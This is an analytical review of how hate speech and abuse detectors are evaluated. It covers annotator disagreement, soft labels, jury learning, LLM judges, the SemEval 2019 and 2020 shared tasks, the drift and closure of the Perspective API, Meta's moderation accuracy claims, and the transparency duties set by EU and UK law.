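The method works worst for annotators who often disagree with others, the people it is supposed to help. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, which covered hate speech as well as subjects such as politeness and emotion. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others who had rated the same text. For every standard deviation of extra disagreement, the algorithms' mean squared error rose by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the answers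 and predictions were yes or no, that would be 2.5 more wrong predictions in every 100. The number of texts an annotator had labelled made no clear difference, so collecting more labels from people who often disagree may not close the gap, although the researchers didn't test this directly.

Even if a platform could perfectly predict how each user would judge a post, it would still have to decide what to do with it. It could hide the post only from users who would probably find it abusive, but removing the post would affect everyone.

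#### Scoring against the distribution

Another option is to keep the share of annotators who chose each label, known as a soft label, and compare it with the detector's score. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that dropped majority labels from its scoring. One of its measures is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions. If six of ten annotators call a post abusive and a detector predicts 50 percent, the distance is |0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.2.

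Gordon and colleagues object that a platform must still make one decision. If it removes a post that 60 percent of people consider abusive, 40 percent will disagree, however accurately the detector predicted the split. A small distance between the predicted and actual splits doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Suppose a platform removes whatever most people find abusive, and 51 percent find a certain post abusive. A prediction of 49 percent has a distance of only 0.04 but leads the platform to wrongly keep the post, while a prediction of 100 percent has a distance of 0.98 and leads it to correctly remove the post.

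Soft labels can still improve the decision by letting a platform set an explicit threshold for removal. A children's game might remove comments that 20 percent of people find abusive, while a political forum might require 80 percent. But few datasets have enough annotators per post to support such a rule. If 40 percent of people would call a post abusive, there is a 22 percent chance that three annotators will all call it harmless, giving it a soft label of zero. Counting objections also works badly for abuse that only members of a small group recognise.

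#### Choosing whose judgement counts

Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning in 2022. A platform's moderator specifies the make-up of a panel, for instance half women and a quarter Black, and a model predicts how people with those characteristics would label each post. The panel's predicted verdict becomes the decision. This answers the objection to the other two methods, because the platform gets one answer and has to say whose judgement produced it.

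According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, moderators who tried the system chose panels more diverse than the full set of annotators, and 14 percent of toxicity decisions changed. The choice of panel therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new decisions were better. A platform could also pick a panel that gives the answers it wants. Because the system predicts each juror's answers, the results of Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that it may be least accurate for jurors with unusual views.

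### Language models as labellers

Researchers increasingly ask language models to supply the labels. When Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench study, they had GPT-5 mini label more than 16,000 new texts. They tested this judge on the original HateBench posts, which already had human labels, and on 900 of the new texts, which they labelled by hand:

| | Original posts | Sample of new texts |
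|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 86.4% | 87.6% |
| Harmless by human label, hateful by the judge's | 748 | 58 |
| Hateful by human label, harmless by the judge's | 270 | 19 |
| F1 for hate | 0.865 | 0.846 |

On both sets, the judge's mistakes about hate were mostly false alarms. Its F1 on the original posts also varied by the group discussed, from 0.754 for Asian people and 0.761 for Black people to 0.959 for Christians.

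This variation would affect the scores of any detector that researchers evaluate against the judge. F1 stays the same if the gold labels and the predictions are swapped, so a detector that matched the human labels perfectly would have an F1 against the judge of about 0.75 on posts about Asian people and 0.96 on posts about Christians. An auditor would report a gap of about 20 points that came entirely from the labels.

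#### When the judge resembles the detector

Becker and colleagues used labels from an OpenAI model to score several detectors, including two of OpenAI's own moderation models. Models from one company may share training data, policies and mistakes. If these do, some of the moderation models' errors will match the labels and count as correct answers.

Suppose a judge mislabels 12 percent of posts. Detector A is also wrong on 12 percent of posts, and half of its errors are the same as the judge's. Detector B is wrong on only 5 percent, and its errors have nothing to do with the judge's:

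| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 88% | 95% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 88% | 84% |

A judge model that shares errors with a detector can rate it above a more accurate one. Becker and colleagues don't report how many errors their judge shared with OpenAI's moderation models, so it is unclear whether this affected their results. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk but may not remove it, because many models are trained on the same web pages.

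#### How models differ from human annotators

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the 11,143 people who had labelled an existing collection of comments. Both had answered the same ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The researchers used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater says so:

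log(probability of an answer / probability of the next milder answer) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − step between the answers

If one rater's threshold is 0.7 higher than another's, the odds of giving the harsher of two neighbouring answers are half as high.

All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's. When Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale from the models' answers and another from people's, the two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Language models may therefore be better at ordering posts for review than at estimating how many are abusive.

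The models' thresholds also depended on the target. All nine had a lower threshold than expected for rating comments about Muslims as hateful, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models significantly less likely to give harsh answers.

Close agreement among the models didn't mean they were using the answer scale properly. On the question about violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, yet the steps between the five answers were out of order, so a stronger answer didn't consistently require a more hateful comment. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* also found that models agree with each other more than people do. Such agreement can come from shared tendencies, so it isn't evidence that models are more often right.

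#### Labels for training and labels for testing

Mistakes in the labels do less damage in training than in testing. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers either on 3,800 comments that people had labelled for $316 or on 24,774 that GPT-5.2 had labelled for $28. They scored all the classifiers against human labels, so GPT-5.2's mistakes didn't count as correct answers. Three of the four classifiers had a higher macro F1 when trained on the larger set, for example 0.771 instead of 0.726.

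The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident when they were wrong. Between 11 and 30 percent of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2 to 14 percent for those trained on human labels. A platform that sends reviewers only the posts classified with low confidence would miss more of the errors made by the GPT-trained classifiers.

GPT-5.2's labels also depended on the question. It marked 30.2 percent of comments as hostile when asked one broad question and 21.8 percent when asked the two questions that the human annotators had answered. Hakimi and colleagues note that people marked a similar share of the test set, 21.7 percent. The two percentages aren't comparable, however, because the test set came from a sample to which the researchers had deliberately added comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile. In that sample, people confirmed only 61 percent of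 the hostile labels that GPT-5.2 gave when asked the two questions.

To find out whether a judge favours a detector, researchers need people to label a random sample of posts, including many on which the judge and the detector agree. If people check only the disagreements, they will miss the mistakes that the two models share.

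## Attempts to agree on common benchmarks and reporting rules

Researchers can compare two detectors fairly only if they test both in the same way. A common standard would have to settle six questions, each of which has more than one reasonable answer.

| Part of the standard | Question | Why people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which posts count as abusive? | Laws and platform policies protect different groups |
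| Sample | Which posts go into the test? | Random posts contain little abuse, and keyword searches miss some kinds of it |
| Labels | Who labels the posts, and by what rule? | Some evaluators want a policy applied, others want people's opinions |
| Metrics | Which errors count, and how much? | Automatic removal, review queues and prevalence estimates need different measures |
| Threshold | Who sets it, and on which posts? | The best threshold depends on prevalence and on the cost of each error |
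| Disclosure | What must evaluators publish? | Full data can expose users and help people evade detection |

Shared tasks are meant to settle most of these questions at once. The organisers release labelled training posts, keep the test labels secret, and rank the predictions that teams send in. Two large tasks on abuse ran in 2019 as part of SemEval, a yearly series of language technology competitions.

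### HatEval

*SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes HatEval, in which 74 teams tried to detect hate speech against women and immigrants in English and Spanish tweets. Two experts and at least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet. The crowd's majority label counted as one vote and each expert's label as one vote, so the two experts together could overrule the crowd.

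Only about 10 percent of the tweets the organisers labelled were hateful, but they raised the share to 42 percent in the English test set. They ranked the entries by macro F1 because they wanted a measure that didn't depend on class sizes, although macro F1 does vary with them. A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 would have a macro F1 of 0.74 on this test set, and 0.58 on one where 10 percent of the tweets were hateful.

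The winning English entry, from the team Fermi, scored 0.651, and the runner-up scored 0.571. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.451, and only 49 percent of the 69 entries beat it. The three best systems all misclassified the same 569 tweets. Of these, 507 were harmless tweets that they flagged, about 29 percent of the harmless tweets in the test. The other 62 were hateful tweets that all three missed, only about 5 percent of the hateful ones. In one of the harmless tweets, the writer fondly quotes her mother calling herself a "bitch". The word was one of the most frequent search terms in the collected tweets, so many harmless tweets in the test probably contained it.

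*CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval 2019 Task 5* describes an entry whose F1 was about 81 percent on the training data but 36 percent on the English test and 64 percent on the Spanish one. The inflation usual in training scores doesn't explain why the English score fell so much further than the Spanish one. One possible cause is that most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection. In English, 65 percent of the hateful tweets about women in the training set attacked an individual, compared with 81 percent in the test set. The change in Spanish was smaller, from 88 to 95 percent.

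HatEval's second subtask shows how much a ranking can depend on the metric. Systems had to decide whether a tweet was hateful, whether it attacked an individual or a group, and whether it was aggressive. The organisers ranked them by

exact match ratio = tweets with all three labels right / all tweets

A harmless tweet has a "no" for all three labels, so a program that called every tweet harmless got all three right for 58 percent of the English tweets (an exact match ratio of 0.58). The best team's entry reached 57 percent. The ranking by average F1 over the three labels was very different. The program scored 0.421, while the fifth-placed entry, with an exact match ratio of 0.399, scored 0.614. A platform that wanted to find aggressive hate would prefer the fifth-placed entry.

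### OffensEval

The other 2019 task, OffensEval, used a much broader definition that counted any swearing as offensive, even if the writer was only complaining about a bad experience (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). Fermi, the team that won HatEval's English task, came 87th out of 104 in OffensEval at separating offensive tweets from others. The team may have entered a different system, so its two ranks don't measure how well one detector transfers, but they do show that a team's rank in one task is a poor guide to its rank in another.

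The winner of that subtask had a macro F1 of 0.829, and the next team had 0.815. The test set had 860 tweets, 240 of them offensive, which gives each score a margin of error of about three points. Comparing two systems on the same tweets is more precise than this margin suggests, but the ranks alone can't show whether the winner was better.

Results for the second subtask, separating targeted insults from general swearing, were even less reliable because only 27 test tweets contained untargeted swearing, but that class accounted for half of the macro F1. Misclassifying one more of these tweets lowered recall for the class by almost four percentage points. The winner used keyword rules and had come 76th in the first subtask.

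#### A larger test with fewer human labels

The following year, the organisers addressed the shortage of data in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) by releasing more than nine million English training tweets, labelled by four models trained on the 2019 data. They also enlarged the English test set to 3,897 tweets. People checked the test tweets that the models had labelled offensive, but no one checked the 2,500 that the models had labelled non-offensive, so nearly nine in ten non-offensive labels in the test set came only from models.

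If the models had missed a subtle insult, the tweet could have entered the test labelled as harmless, and a system that recognised the insult would have lost points. Fifty-eight teams used the model-labelled training tweets, so their systems could have learned the same mistakes that the test rewarded. The organisers report almost perfect agreement between annotators, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.988, but they measured it on a small sample of tweets that the models had labelled offensive. This score doesn't show how many of the 2,500 unchecked tweets were offensive.

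The best macro F1 was 0.920, nine points above the 2019 winner's score. The two test sets differ too much for this gap to measure progress. The top 21 teams scored within one point of each other, which is roughly the margin of error for a test of this size.

The 2020 task covered five languages under one labelling scheme, but each language team found and labelled its posts differently:

| Language | How the team found posts | Who labelled them | Offensive posts in the test |
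|---|---|---|---|
| English | Random tweets, sorted by models | People and models | 1,090 of 3,897 |
| Arabic | Tweets with at least two words used to address someone | One native speaker, with a sample checked | 402 of 2,000 |
| Danish | Facebook, Reddit and newspaper comments, some found with abusive terms | Men aged 25 to 40 | 41 of 329 |
| Greek | Tweets with popular hashtags, insults or "you are" | Three volunteers per tweet | 425 of 1,544 |
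| Turkish | Random tweets containing common words | Usually one volunteer per tweet | 716 of 3,528 |

Zampieri and colleagues hoped that a common labelling scheme would make datasets more consistent. The scheme gave the labels the same names, but a higher score in Greek than in Turkish could still result from differences in the annotators or in the search terms used to collect the data. The Danish test set has 41 offensive comments, so a recall of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

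### Describing how a dataset was made

Researchers who can't agree on one way to build a dataset can still describe how they built theirs. The Danish team published a data statement, a format that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018. It records why the researchers chose the texts, which variety of the language they contain, who wrote them, who labelled them and in what situation people were writing. The Danish statement shows that only men in a narrow age range labelled the comments. Readers can't tell from this how women would have labelled them, but they know to test it.

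Bertie Vidgen and Leon Derczynski published a review of training data for abuse detection in 2020, along with an online catalogue. A catalogue makes it easier to find datasets for a given language or type of abuse, and to notice which languages have none. But it doesn't make the datasets compatible. In *LSV-UdS at HASOC 2019*, Ruiter, Rahman and Klakow tried adding outside datasets to the training data for a shared task and found that the datasets were not compatible with one another.

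Studies also document their results inconsistently. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of the 56 studies (35.7 percent) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies. 30.4 percent fully addressed implicit hate, and 44.6 percent gave information about computing costs.

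These percentages describe what researchers reported, not how fair the detectors were. A study would count in the field's favour if it published a large gap between groups, but not if it tested a fair detector only for accuracy. The percentages also depend on how strictly the reviewers interpreted "fully", because a paper may give error rates for men and women but ignore dialect. With 56 studies, the margin of error is about 13 points even if they are typical of the field. The improvement since 2022 is encouraging, but two papers that report fairness may still use different groups, thresholds and measures.

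### Posts that disappear

A well-documented dataset can still change after publication. To protect users and comply with platform rules, researchers often release only post IDs, and others have to download the text from the platform. They can't retrieve posts that users or the platform have since deleted.

Suppose a dataset has 300 abusive and 700 harmless posts, and a detector has a recall of 0.85, a false-positive rate of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.86. Two years later, 40 percent of the abusive posts and 10 percent of the harmless ones are no longer available. If the platform removed the most blatant abuse first, recall on the remaining posts might fall to 0.75 and F1 to 0.78, although the detector and the labelling rule hadn't changed. A team that tested a new detector on the remaining posts and compared its score with the old published one would underestimate the new detector.

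Sharing the full text avoids this problem but exposes the people who wrote the posts and those they attacked. Hartmann and colleagues point out that better measurement would make this conflict worse, because it requires information about speakers, conversations and annotators. That means collecting more personal data, often about people who already receive a lot of abuse.

Platforms can also stop researchers from collecting new posts. Hartmann and colleagues report that since 2024 platforms have restricted researchers' access to data, cut moderation staff and loosened their rules. Even a team that can afford the labelling would therefore find it hard to collect another random day of tweets like HateDay's. Researchers can still use public collections, but they can't check whether those collections resemble a platform's current posts.

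### Services that change without notice

Commercial services create a different problem, because the detector can change while the text stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. Its makers had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020, and 21,744 scored above 0.5 for toxicity. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings with Perspective in February 2023, only 11,676 did. They describe this as a fall of 49 percent, though the two counts give 46 percent.

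The change also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had used Perspective to score text generated by 37 models, adding new models over time. Rescoring all the existing text in April 2023, only about six months after the benchmark started, changed the share of text rated toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

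Research papers have the same problem when they copy older scores to save work. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published worst-case toxicity score of 33.2 percent, which fell to 23.6 percent when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored its output. The UDDIA paper took competing methods' scores from an earlier publication. If Perspective became more lenient between the two publications, UDDIA would have gained an advantage unrelated to its output.

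Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the generated text and the date it was scored, and rescore everything before comparing methods. They also recommend that each benchmark include a control set, a fixed collection of texts that researchers run through the scoring service whenever they add a new model. If the service flagged 400 of 2,000 control texts in March and 310 in September, it must have changed, and all the earlier results need rescoring. Users can detect a change this way but can't reverse it, because they have no access to the old version.

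#### The end of Perspective

Rescoring with Perspective will no longer be possible after it closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. It has named no successor and is offering no direct help with migration, though it says other tools inspired by Perspective are available. It planned to stop handling requests for access or larger quotas after February.

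The loss affects many kinds of research. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested Perspective as a detector, 50 used it to study online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data. Some researchers labelled posts with Perspective, trained a classifier on those labels and then evaluated the classifier with Perspective, so copying Perspective's mistakes improved the classifier's score.

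Other faults were hard for users to notice. Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text and could therefore miss abuse at the end of a long post, but this limit wasn't in its documentation. Its published definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators for its training data could label a comment toxic if it was only one of these. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they know about many of these problems because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. The lack of similar criticism of other commercial services is therefore weak evidence that they are better.

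To preserve some of the record, the team has released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. Future researchers can use any threshold to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions, and can compare a new detector with Perspective on those texts, but not on posts written later or in other communities.

Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a replacement. These include a fixed version that researchers can cite, a stated scope, separate results for each language, independence from the systems it evaluates, and funding from several institutions. They conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, offers a single model name, which always points to its latest model. Downloadable models such as LlamaGuard let users keep a copy, but their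 definition of abuse is in a prompt, which researchers also have to save.

This kind of stewardship has precedents. The evaluation software maintained by EleutherAI, an open research group, gives each test a version number that changes when the test does. Meta transferred Dynabench, its platform for collecting difficult test cases, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Neither provides a toxicity detector, and Hartmann and colleagues have not tested one that meets their requirements or estimated its cost. They also want the score to reflect how many people agree that a post is toxic, which suits research on opinion better than moderation based on written rules.

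### What platforms disclose

Outsiders can rerun a public classifier, but to evaluate the systems that decide what stays on a platform, they mostly depend on the company's own figures. Hutchinson (2026) reported in June, in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, that AI did half of Meta's content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year.

In November, Meta defended its newer systems in a statement to the *Guardian*, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta said its latest tests showed that the systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10 percent more real violations. But Meta employees told the newspaper that the change to these systems was a mess, and that AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that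 should stay up. Some teams had lost a third or half of their staff, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Meta's figures depend heavily on what it counts as a mistake. Suppose human reviewers check 10,000 posts, 1,000 of which break the rules. They catch 800 of the violations and wrongly remove 200 harmless posts. An AI system that finds 10 percent more violations catches 880. The other half of the claim could then mean any of these:

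| What falls by 13 percent | Harmless posts the AI removes | Precision (people: 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong removals | 174 | 83.5% |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 185 | 82.6% |
| Wrong removals and missed violations added together | 228 | 79.4% |

In the last case, Meta's statement would be true even though the AI removed 14 percent more harmless posts than people did. The phrase about enforcement suggests one of the first two meanings, but the statement doesn't define the phrase.

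The average could also hide the problem employees described. If nine in ten human mistakes are in languages where the AI makes 20 percent fewer, and the rest are in languages where it makes 50 percent more, the total still falls by 13 percent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). Even if the AI has a lower error rate everywhere, it may make more mistakes in total because it reviews more posts. Meta's figures and its employees' account could therefore both be accurate.

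To interpret the statement, a reader would need to know at least:

- how Meta defined a mistake, and how many of each kind people and the AI made;
- whether both judged the same posts, and how Meta chose them;
- which rules and languages the test covered, with results for each;
- who decided the correct answers, and whether they knew which answers came from the AI;
- which human reviewers took part, and how much time and context they had;
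- what threshold the AI used, and whether it is the one in use on the platform.

The employees' account is also limited. They were anonymous and gave no error rates, and people who handle complaints mostly see decisions that went wrong. But they are the better source on whether a user can get a mistake corrected, because accuracy tests don't measure that.

### What the law requires

Hartmann and colleagues observe that European and British laws now impose duties that assume harmful content can be measured. The EU's Digital Services Act requires providers, except small companies, to publish a transparency report at least once a year. Those that moderate automatically must describe the system's purpose and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Very large platforms must report every six months and break these indicators down by official EU language. The European Commission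 has issued common templates for the reports, which apply to data collected since July 2025.

The Act doesn't give a formula for accuracy or the error rate, and different calculations can produce very different numbers. Suppose software removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 2,000 posts. A careful check of a random sample of the removed posts finds that 10 percent should have stayed up.

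| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 2,000 / 100,000 | 2% |
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 2,000 / 5,000 | 40% |
| Wrong removals in a random sample | – | 10% |

The first figure is low because most people whose posts were wrongly removed never appealed. It would fall further if the platform made appeals harder, so a platform could report fewer errors while treating its users worse. The second is high because people appeal mainly when they think they have a good case. Only the third estimates how often removals are wrong, and none of the three measures how much abuse the software missed.

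A breakdown by language is a partial test of the Meta employees' complaint, but it covers only official EU languages, which do not include Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. The figures may also combine hate speech with spam or nudity, which are often easier to detect. Readers would need results for each type of violation within each language to assess abuse detection.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to consider how accurate, effective and free of bias an automated detection technology is before recommending it in a code of practice. Ofcom's first code on illegal content asks certain services to scan for known images of child sexual abuse and to strike a suitable balance between precision and recall, but sets no number for either. Matching copies of known images is much easier than judging whether a new sentence is hateful, so a service couldn't simply apply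 the same targets to hate speech. Leaving the numbers open lets services adapt their systems to different risks, but it also allows two services with very different error rates to comply.

### One benchmark or many

The case for shared benchmarks is strong. In HatEval, about half the English entries did no better than a simple classifier, which the teams might never have discovered by testing on their own data. A common test also spreads the cost of labelling and makes it harder for a company to pick the dataset that flatters its product. Perspective became popular partly because so many studies already used it, which made their results look comparable.

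A detector can do well on a common definition and still be wrong for the platform that uses it. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity note that free speech law in the United States protects hate speech, while many other countries legally define it around attacks on minorities that incite violence or unrest. Even OffensEval's detailed labels are hard to convert from one policy to another. The organisers marked whether an insult was aimed at a group, but they included political groups and counted a tweet calling a whole country morons. A platform that protects religion and race but not political views would have to relabel those tweets.

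A test based on a platform's own rules avoids this. HateModerate, for example, sorts test posts by the clauses of Facebook's hate speech policy, so a low score on one group of posts shows which rule the detector fails to apply. This is especially useful for testing language models. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Rules*, argue that Facebook's written policy became more like precise rules, such as a speed limit, while AI enforces it more like a general ban on reckless driving. Testing each clause can show where enforcement differs from the written policy.

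A test based on a platform's policy becomes outdated when the policy changes. Meta relaxed its restrictions on some controversial topics in January 2025, so a post that broke a clause when HateModerate was built may be allowed now. Someone has to check the labels again after every revision. A platform could keep its own test current more easily, but outsiders would have to trust the company's choice of cases.

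Communities that receive abuse may also recognise forms of it that general benchmarks and platform staff would leave out. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* describes a video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which refers to Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, also asks how well language models find abuse in usernames and audio, which a test made only of posts would not cover. The organisation develops its own detection tools and has an interest in stricter enforcement, so a test built from its examples would also need harmless uses of the same emoji, labelled by people outside the organisation.

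Evaluators can use different tests and still report the results in the same way. If they publish the detector's score for every post and each annotator's answer, readers can apply their own threshold, voting rule and metric. Where privacy makes that impossible, confusion matrices at the threshold in use, one for each language and target group, would let readers calculate precision, recall and the false-positive rate. The report should also give the policy, the date, the version of the detector and any prompt.

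A small shared benchmark could serve as the control set that Pozzobon and colleagues recommend. A platform would run it after every update, alongside tests for its own policy and communities.
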